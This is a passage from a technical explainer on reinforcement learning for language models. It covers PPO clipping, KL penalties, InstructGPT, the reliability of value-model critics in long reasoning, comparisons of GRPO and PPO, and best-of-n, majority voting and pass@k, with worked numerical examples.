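$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

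The *old policy* $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that generated the batch. Suppose the probability of step B has risen from 0.30 to 0.39, so its ratio is 1.3, and the probability of A has fallen from 0.70 to 0.61, so its ratio is about 0.87. Multiplying each advantage by its ratio and averaging over the old policy's choices gives

$$0.30 \times 1.3 \times 0.49 + 0.70 \times 0.87 \times (-0.21) \approx 0.063.$$

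This matches the real improvement in the success rate, from 41% to 47.3%. In longer responses the match is only approximate, because changes to early tokens also change which later states the policy reaches, and a single token's ratio doesn't account for that.

Maximising the ratio times the estimated advantage would push the probability of any token with a positive estimate as high as possible. This can do harm because the estimates are inexact. A lucky rollout can make step A look better than it is, and repeated updates on the same batch would amplify the mistake.

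### Clipping

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the gain from moving the ratio away from 1. Their objective is

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$.

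For step B at a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped product is $1.3 \times 0.49 = 0.637$ and the clipped one is $1.2 \times 0.49 = 0.588$. The objective takes the smaller, 0.588. A small further increase in B's probability leaves this number unchanged, so the gradient for this term is zero, and the batch stops pushing B upwards. The table adds the other possibilities:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
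|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.49 | 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.588 | none |
| +0.49 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.392 | 0.343 | raises the probability |
| −0.21 | 0.7 | −0.147 | −0.168 | −0.168 | none |
| −0.21 | 1.3 | −0.273 | −0.252 | −0.273 | lowers the probability |

Step A has a negative advantage, so the updates should reduce its probability. Once the ratio falls below 0.8, the objective stays at −0.168 and the batch stops pushing the probability down. If A has instead become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still lower its probability. Without the minimum, a token whose probability had moved too far in the wrong direction would get no correction.

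Clipping acts only after a token's ratio has left the range 0.8 to 1.2. Even then, the ratio can move further out, because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one token affects the others. Clipping also applies to each token separately, so small changes can add up to a large change in the probability of a whole response. If every token in a 2,000-token response had a ratio of 1.01, well within the range, the response would be more than 400 million times as likely as before.

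At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with estimated advantages, and clipping matters only for later updates on that batch.

An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, capped the average KL divergence from the old policy but was more complicated to compute. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to such a cap that avoids the demanding second-order computation. The 2017 paper tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, mostly because it did very badly on one task. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so these scores are weak evidence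 about the best settings for a language model.

PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 of 49 Atari games. Over the last 100 episodes, it had the highest average in 19 games, while a rival algorithm called ACER had the highest in 28. Schulman and colleagues emphasise that PPO was much simpler than ACER.

### The penalty at every token

Clipping compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch, and that version changes in every iteration. It therefore can't stop the policy from drifting a long way over hundreds of iterations. The KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed reference policy instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, write the usual combination of penalty and outcome as

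$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = n, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the numerator is the policy that generated the response. With $\beta = 0.02$, a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference policy has a penalty of about 0.014. A token that has become less likely gets a small bonus.

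The log-ratios add up along the response, and the average of their sum over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. The expected total of these rewards is therefore the penalised objective, whose ideal solution is the reweighted reference policy $\pi^*$. The critic has to predict the remaining penalties as well as the outcome.

### One training iteration

Standard PPO for language models involves four networks:

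| Network | What it does | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes responses and assigns token probabilities | yes |
| Reference policy | supplies token probabilities for the KL penalty | no |
| Reward model | scores each finished response | no |
| Value model (the critic) | predicts the remaining reward from each partial response | yes |

A programmatic checker can replace the reward model when each training problem has a known answer or a set of tests. The checker has no weights to train or hold in memory, but PPO still needs a critic because the checker can't evaluate an unfinished solution.

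An iteration then runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The program draws a batch of prompts. The current policy writes responses, and the program records the probability of every token. This version of the policy is now $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. **Score.** The checker or reward model gives each finished response its outcome reward $R$.
3. **Add the KL penalty.** The reference policy computes its own probability for each token in the same responses. The program subtracts the penalties and adds $R$ at the last token.
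4. **Estimate advantages.** The critic makes a prediction before every token. The program computes the errors $\delta_t$ and works backwards to get $\hat{A}_t$. It also stores a target for the critic, $\hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's current prediction.
5. **Update the policy.** The program splits the batch into smaller groups, called minibatches, and takes a gradient step on the clipped objective for each, sometimes going through the whole batch more than once. The advantages and old probabilities stay fixed.
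6. **Update the critic.** The program adjusts the critic to reduce $(V(s_t) - \hat{G}_t)^2$, averaged over all tokens. It then discards the responses and returns to the first step.

Some implementations train the policy and critic on the same minibatches, but all must compute the advantages before updating the critic. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues gives an extreme example in which the critic is updated first and fits the batch so closely that every $\delta_t$ becomes zero, which makes the policy gradient zero too.

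### InstructGPT

PPO reached language models through work on human preferences. Researchers had already used it for tasks such as summarisation when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The method had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on pairs drawn from these rankings. Finally, they used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against the reward model, with the fine-tuned model as it was before PPO serving as the reference policy.

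Each batch contained 512 responses, which the program split into eight minibatches and used once. Training covered 256,000 responses, or about 500 iterations, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.02$ and no discounting. By comparison, the 2017 robot experiments went through each batch ten times, making 320 small updates before collecting new data.

The reward model and critic each had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. The critic started from the reward model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a less suitable starting point for the critic.

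In the main comparison, the contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Both fine-tuning and PPO contributed to this gain, since the contractors rated models with only fine-tuning between GPT-3 and the PPO models. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

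PPO also made the models worse at some standard tests. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the 175-billion-parameter model's score with worked examples in the prompt fell from 69.8 before any of this training to 52.0 after PPO. Multiplying $\beta$ by 100 in a smaller model didn't repair such losses. Mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the PPO updates brought the SQuAD score back to 69.9, and the models that the paper calls InstructGPT were trained this way. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy evidently doesn't protect every ability, perhaps because that movement is measured only on the prompts used in training.

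### PPO with an answer checker

For maths training, developers can simplify the procedure considerably. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a binary reward for the final answer and set $\beta = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Their method therefore needs neither a reward model nor a reference policy during training, and the final reward doesn't fade. The estimated advantage becomes

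$$\hat{A}_t = R(x,y) - V(s_t),$$

and the critic's target at every token is simply the outcome $R$.

In the successful solution that opens with step A, the three decisions have advantages of 0.59, 0.80 and 0.35. The outcome is 1 for all three, so the differences come entirely from the critic's predictions. If the critic predicted 0.41 throughout, all three decisions would have an advantage of 0.59, and PPO would no longer distinguish a poor opening from the step that recovered from it.

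## Whether PPO's value model helps in long reasoning

PPO can credit the right steps only if its value model's predictions change when the chance of success changes. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they often didn't. Some researchers have tried to fix the value model, while others train without one.

### Testing the critic with fresh continuations

A language model can restart from any partial solution, so an experimenter can measure a critic's errors directly. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) did this in *VinePPO* with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on MATH problems. At each reasoning step, they sampled 256 continuations from the policy and treated the fraction that succeeded as the true value. This estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

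PPO's critic often gave high values to partial solutions that had almost no chance of success, and low values to good ones. Its accuracy improved during training, but even then only about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. The errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where prediction should be easier because less remains undecided. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorised typical early steps and couldn't generalise to later ones, which vary more.

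They also tested whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. From the same partial solution, they sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the step whose true value was highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. Near ties may explain some of its mistakes, since most steps barely change the chance of success. But when they instead averaged the outcomes of a few fresh continuations from each step, they identified the best step with high accuracy, so the differences were large enough to detect.

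This critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. The critic had seemed fine by this standard check, but a critic can score this well without being able to compare steps. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 at every token for the first half and 0.05 at every token for the second explains 81% of the variance in outcomes.

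Kazemnejad and colleagues then removed the critic. Their method, VinePPO, instead samples nine continuations from the end of each step and uses the fraction that succeed as the value. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The rest of PPO stays the same, so any difference in results comes from the value estimates. The table shows accuracy on test problems and includes GRPO, which has no critic, for comparison.

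| Model and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

On MATH, the smaller model reached 19.9% with only one continuation per step, better than PPO with a critic. The extra sampling made each iteration up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger one, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one.

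Sampling continuations from each step would be much less practical for long chains of thought. If a solution has 100 steps and each continuation brings it back to its original length, nine continuations per step take about 450 times as many tokens as the solution.

PPO beat GRPO in every row, although its critic could hardly rank steps. A critic that can only tell hard problems from easy ones still provides a baseline that makes the updates less noisy. The comparison may also favour PPO somewhat, because Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings and used them as the starting point for tuning GRPO.

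### Value flattening

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in critics for Qwen3 models. They estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using at least 128 continuations per point. The true value often jumped between one point and the next, while the critic's prediction hardly moved or went the wrong way. They call this *value flattening*. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful from failed responses, but its predictions varied less within each response.

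One of their explanations starts from the critic's targets. With $\lambda = 1$ and a single final reward, the target at every token is the outcome $R$. Let $V_1, \ldots, V_n$ be the critic's predictions for a response of $n$ tokens and $\bar{V}$ their average. The squared loss then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(R - V_t)^2 = (R - \bar{V})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(V_t - \bar{V})^2.$$

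The first part is the error of the average prediction, and the second is a penalty on any variation in the predictions within the response. For example, in the solution to the counting problem that opens with step A, identifies the overlaps and reaches 252, the correct predictions before the three decisions are 0.41, 0.20 and 0.65. Their loss is 0.370, of which 0.034 is the penalty on variation. Predicting the average, 0.42, all three times would lower the loss to 0.336, so training on this response moves the critic away from the correct predictions.

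That can't be the whole explanation, because over many rollouts the same loss is lowest when the critic predicts the true values. So the flattening must come from how a critic learns from limited data.

The other explanation is that, during this learning process, an update for one partial response also changes the critic's predictions for neighbouring ones. Neighbouring partial responses differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and a response of 8,000 tokens produces thousands of similar updates towards the same outcome. Li and colleagues confirmed that the updates were most alike for nearby tokens. They also trained critics on a simulated maze, where they could compare the predictions with the true values. As the maze grew, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

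Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy update doesn't change. This reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The policies improved too:

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
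|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, seven maths benchmarks | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, six general benchmarks | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, seven maths benchmarks | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, six general benchmarks | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The eight-point gain in the first row may partly reflect a poor PPO run. On 500 MATH problems, PPO scored eight points below GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter model but one point above it with the larger model. The two-point gain for the larger model may better show how much the method adds.

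The spacing of the points seems to matter as well as their number. When Li and colleagues placed the three points at random, accuracy on the maths benchmarks was 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random placement applies the penalty on variation to just as few tokens, so reducing that penalty isn't enough alone. Training the critic at 16 or 64 points also lost most of the benefit. The extra point near the end of long responses raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and greatly reduced repetitive text, so some of the improvement may come from training the critic on how responses end.

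### Relying less on the critic

The harm done by a flat critic depends on $\lambda$, the parameter that sets how much PPO's advantage estimates rely on the critic's later predictions. Suppose the critic predicts $c$ at every token of a response with $n$ tokens. All the temporal-difference errors are then zero except the last, which is $R - c$, and generalised advantage estimation gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{n-t}(R - c).$$

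At $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the advantage $R - c$, and the critic only provides a baseline for the whole problem. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 positions before the end gets only 0.6% of that amount. PPO would then mostly train the closing lines of a solution, with little effect on the reasoning that led to them.

*CVPO* (Jia, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier methods that address this problem. VC-PPO pretrains the critic first, because a critic with poor initial predictions can mislead the policy from the first update. InstructGPT's critic, for example, started from a reward model that had learned to score finished responses, so its initial predictions for unfinished ones may have been inaccurate.

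VC-PPO also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. A low $\lambda$ would make the critic learn mostly from its own later predictions, so VC-PPO trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$. The policy can still use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.

VAPO builds on VC-PPO and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of each response, using the rule described in the previous section. The outcome then keeps roughly the same direct weight at the first token, regardless of the response's length.

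Open-Reasoner-Zero sets $\lambda = 1$ and uses the critic only as a baseline. The critic's errors then can't bias the policy gradient, but the updates are noisier, and Jia and colleagues say that training fluctuates more as a result. This may hurt performance only slightly. Wei and colleagues found that in simulated control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of a version that relied lightly on the critic's later predictions.

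According to Jia and colleagues, VAPO outperformed GRPO on a range of maths tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that such comparisons typically use a single batch size (512 responses for VAPO), so the result might not hold at other sizes.

### Critics that reason before they predict

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adopted VC-PPO's pretraining and critic targets but found that these weren't enough to produce an accurate critic. They argue that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation, because it has to read a partial solution and output a number in a single pass through the network.

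Part of the argument is theoretical. For some artificial decision problems, calculating the value takes more sequential steps than a fixed-depth network is believed to be able to perform, even if each layer is very wide. A chain of thought removes this limit by letting the network run many times. However, the proof relies on these artificial problems, and the values of partial solutions to ordinary maths problems may be easier to calculate.

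Their experiment is more persuasive. They kept the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its values, repeating each training run ten times. Ordinary critics had about the same error at every size, and the error varied considerably from run to run. Critics that wrote a chain of thought before predicting had lower error at every size, and their error fell as model size increased.

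In the full method, called GenAC, the critic's prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and its recent average success rate. The critic assesses the solution in writing and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get a prediction $\hat{v}$. Training begins with examples of such assessments by GPT-5 and continues with reinforcement learning, using a reward of $1 - (R - \hat{v})^2$. If the true value is 0.2, a prediction of 0.2 earns the highest average reward.

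The trained 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 given the same prompt. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5's lack of information about the policy. Judging whether a solution is on the right track is different from estimating how often a particular small model will finish it.

Shan and colleagues also repeated the ranking test with different numbers of candidate steps:

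| Candidates | Random guessing | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic did somewhat better here than in the VinePPO experiments, and the reasoning critic clearly outperformed it. But when choosing among eight candidate steps, the reasoning critic still picked the wrong one two thirds of the time.

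The improvement in the policy was smaller. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 51.9% with GenAC, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Each GenAC iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. Most of the gain came from two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together contain only 70 problems. On 500 MATH problems there was practically no difference. But Shan and colleagues report that GenAC kept its lead when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

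### Critics that see the solution

During training, developers usually have information that the policy doesn't, such as the correct answer. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives this information to the critic. As with any baseline, this leaves the average policy gradient unchanged if the extra information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference solution meets this condition, and so do other responses to the same problem and their rewards, provided the policy wrote those responses independently. The current response's later tokens and reward don't meet it, because the chosen token can affect them.

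Venkatraman and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so the extra information can only change how noisy the updates are. Sudoku shows why it might help. To evaluate a move halfway through a puzzle, an ordinary critic has to determine whether the grid can still be completed, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. A critic that is given the completed grid only has to compare the partial grid with it.

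They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four settings. The critic with extra information led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic in all four, and higher rewards than GRPO's group-average baseline in the three settings where they compared the two. The gain was largest for Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. In a task about predicting a program's inputs or outputs, the critic was given the other three responses to the same problem and their scores, but not the solution. On this task, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while the better-informed critic did better than both. The rewards are averages over two or three runs and were measured on the training tasks, so they don't show how well the gains carry over to new problems.

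Wei and colleagues found no such benefit in maths. After 100 training steps, a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variance in outcomes at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without it. But the two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, and the resulting policies scored within 0.3 points of each other on average across five benchmarks. The reference solution makes a nearly finished response easy to evaluate, but by then the policy has few decisions left to make.

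### Dropping the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from other responses to the same problem. The program samples a group of $G$ responses and gives them outcome rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$. Every token in response $i$ then gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation.

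Suppose four responses to the counting problem all open with step A, in the same words. Three add the counts without correcting for overlaps, and the fourth corrects for them and reaches 252. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ignores the overlaps | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2, ignores the overlaps | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
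| 3, ignores the overlaps | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4, corrects for the overlaps | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

The advantages add up to zero, so if every token has equal weight in the loss, this group doesn't change the probability of the shared opening. In this comparison, step A correctly gets no credit for the success of the fourth response.

GRPO doesn't distinguish between the steps that come after the responses diverge. Every later token in the fourth response gets +1.73, whether it belongs to the sentence about the overlaps, an irrelevant remark or a mistake that the response later fixes. An accurate critic would give the sentence about the overlaps more credit, because the chance of success rises there. Long responses usually diverge early, so this problem affects nearly all of their tokens. Over many more groups, the credit for irrelevant remarks will eventually average out, but that takes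 a lot of data.

Groups in which every response gets the same reward provide no signal. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 will contain no correct response. Dividing the differences in reward by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups with a rare success or failure. In a group of 16, the division multiplies the differences by 2.0 if half the responses are correct and by 4.1 if only one is. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division.

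In return, GRPO is simpler and needs less memory. In the VinePPO experiments, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter policy took up 112 GB, including the data its training algorithm stores. GRPO also isn't affected by a critic's errors, because it doesn't use one. But according to Venkatraman and colleagues, the program has to wait for the slowest response in each group before it can calculate any advantages.

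The best-known evidence for GRPO comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first learning from example solutions. The 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that a majority vote over several responses reached 86.7%. Strong reasoning therefore doesn't require a critic, but this result leaves open whether a good critic would have helped.

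Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO have produced mixed results. In the VinePPO experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 6.4 points lower than PPO on MATH. In Li and colleagues' maths tests, GRPO scored 1.7 points higher than PPO with the smaller model and 0.6 points lower with the larger one. Shan and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 points between GRPO and VC-PPO.

Venkatraman and colleagues propose a compromise called TETHER, which uses a weighted average of the group baseline and the critic's prediction. TETHER chooses the weight so that the average best predicts the observed rewards. It can therefore rely mostly on the group baseline when the critic is poor, and partly distinguish between tokens when the critic is good.

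### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the comparison depends on how many responses each update uses. They carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest with small networks on simulated control tasks.

Their explanation compares the direction of an estimated gradient with the direction of the true one. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

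$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine that remains when the batch is large enough to average out sampling noise. The *noise scale* $\nu$ measures how noisy the estimates are relative to the average gradient. Relying on an imperfect critic can reduce both.

Suppose, using invented figures, that PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000 responses, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 2,170 responses. A larger batch reduces the noise in both methods but can't correct the bias from PPO's critic.

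In the language-model experiments, both methods used the same update rule but estimated advantages differently. The rule ignores tokens whose probability ratio is below 0.5 or above 5, so it differs somewhat from PPO's usual clipping. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. With a lower $\alpha$, the estimate relies more on the critic, and at 0.1 the outcome has almost no direct weight at the start of a long response.

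Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. For longer tasks, they trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that runs commands in a terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per task. The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
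|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO beat GRPO at small batch sizes, by up to 2.7 points in maths and 5.9 points on the terminal tasks. At the largest sizes, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that relied less on the critic. It beat the version that relied on the critic most, as the theory would predict if that version's gradient is the most biased.

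GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on the terminal tasks than in maths. The control tasks showed a similar pattern. For a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200. The terminal and maths experiments differ in many other ways, including the starting model, so length may not be the only cause of the difference in batch size.

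Batch size may also explain why some of the other comparisons were so close. Li and colleagues collected 512 responses at a time and used 256 for each update. Wei and colleagues, with a batch size of 256, found a difference of less than one point between GRPO and the better versions of PPO. The much larger gap in the VinePPO experiments remains unexplained.

Larger batches take more computing time, so Wei and colleagues also estimated the time for each run. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8 and took 91 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 hours to reach a similar score of 32.9. These estimates leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 hours but could serve several runs. Including all of it would raise PPO's total to 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 responses per update, however, GRPO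 matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

A critic therefore looks most useful when collecting responses takes a lot of time, computing or money. On the terminal tasks, generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's computing time, and the estimates don't include the CPUs that ran the agents' commands. Real agents may also have to pay for external tools or wait for slow software, which would be another reason to learn more from each response.

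The terminal results are less certain than the maths results, which come from three training runs each. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal configuration only once, so the reported error margins cover variation between evaluations but not between training runs. The experiments on both tasks used small models and a fixed number of updates.

PPO's critics also received privileged information in both tasks. In maths this was the reference solution, which made little difference to the final policies. On the terminal tasks it included the grading tests and the required final state of the computer, and Wei and colleagues didn't test a critic without it. The Sudoku results suggest that such information could help considerably in tasks with many turns, so PPO's lead of 5.9 points may be larger than it would be with an ordinary critic.

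## Best-of-n and beam search with a value model

A value model can also improve a policy's answers without changing the policy's weights. The simplest search samples several complete responses and chooses among them. With a value model, the search can start choosing before the responses are finished.

### Choosing among finished responses

*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, samples several responses and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wang and Nie (2025) explain in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* that a hard problem can often be solved in several valid ways, so agreement between independent responses is a reason to trust the answer. Majority voting needs only a way to tell whether two answers are the same, not a reward model.

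*Best-of-n* samples $n$ complete responses and returns the one that a reward model or checker scores highest. The GSM8K verifiers worked this way, with $n = 100$. *Score-weighted voting* combines the two ideas. It adds up the scores of all the responses that give the same answer, and returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} r(x, y_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer in response $y_i$ and $r$ is the score. A value model can supply these scores too, because its prediction for a finished response estimates whether that response is correct.

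Here are two invented groups of responses to the counting problem, whose correct answer is 252. The scores are in brackets.

| Four responses | Majority vote | Best-of-4 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 (0.3), 280 (0.3), 280 (0.2), 252 (0.9) | 280 | 252 | 252, by 0.9 to 0.8 |
| 252 (0.7), 252 (0.6), 280 (0.8), 271 (0.2) | 252 | 280 | 252, by 1.3 to 0.8 |

In the top row, three responses make the same mistake and outvote the correct one. In the bottom row, the reward model overrates a wrong response, and best-of-4 returns it. The weighted vote picks the correct answer in both rows, though it would have picked the wrong one in the top row if the three wrong responses had scored slightly higher.

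More samples don't always help a majority vote. If every failed solution that opens with step A ends in 280, the policy gives the wrong answer, 280, with probability 0.56 and the correct answer, 252, with probability 0.41. Sampling more responses then makes the vote more likely to return 280. If a reward model gives responses ending in 252 an average score of 0.7 and those ending in 280 an average of 0.4, we can weight each vote by its score. Each sampled response then adds an average of $0.41 \times 0.7 = 0.287$ to the total for 252 and $0.56 \times 0.4 = 0.224$ to the total for 280, so with enough samples the weighted vote returns 252.

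### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For the counting problem, $1 - 0.59^4 \approx 0.88$, so at least one of four samples is correct 88% of the time. Best-of-4 reaches this accuracy only with a perfect checker. Choosing one of the four at random would give the right answer 41% of the time, and a useful but imperfect reward model would give an accuracy between the two.

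With a perfect checker and random tie-breaking, best-of-4 also solves the outcome objective exactly for this problem. It raises the total probability of the correct responses from 0.41 to 0.88 and leaves their relative proportions unchanged, as the formula for $\pi^*$ does. The odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 10.4, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.43$. On a problem the policy rarely solves, four samples raise the odds by a factor of only about 4, so the matching $\beta$ is larger.

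On a benchmark, pass@k is an average over problems, and it can be much lower than the average success rate would suggest. For example, two problems with success rates of 80% and 2% have an average success rate of 41%. With four samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 99.8% for the first problem and 7.8% for the second, so pass@4 is 54%. If both problems had a success rate of 41%, it would be 88%.

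The gap between pass@k and best-of-n is the share of problems for which the policy writes a correct solution but the reward model ranks a wrong one above it. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured this gap in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and its companion process reward model on 23 sets of maths problems. On average, at least one of eight responses was correct for 79.8% of problems. Best-of-8 scored 72.7%, about 7 percentage points lower, and majority voting scored 71.4%.

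With a process reward model, best-of-n also needs a rule for combining the step scores. The 72.7% comes from using only the last step's score. The average, the minimum and the product of the step scores did about as well, but the maximum scored only 68.8%, presumably because one good step doesn't make up for a bad one.

### Choosing before the end

Best-of-n generates every response in full, including the ones that go wrong in the first sentence. Scoring partial solutions with a value model can save computation, because the program drops the poor ones before finishing them.

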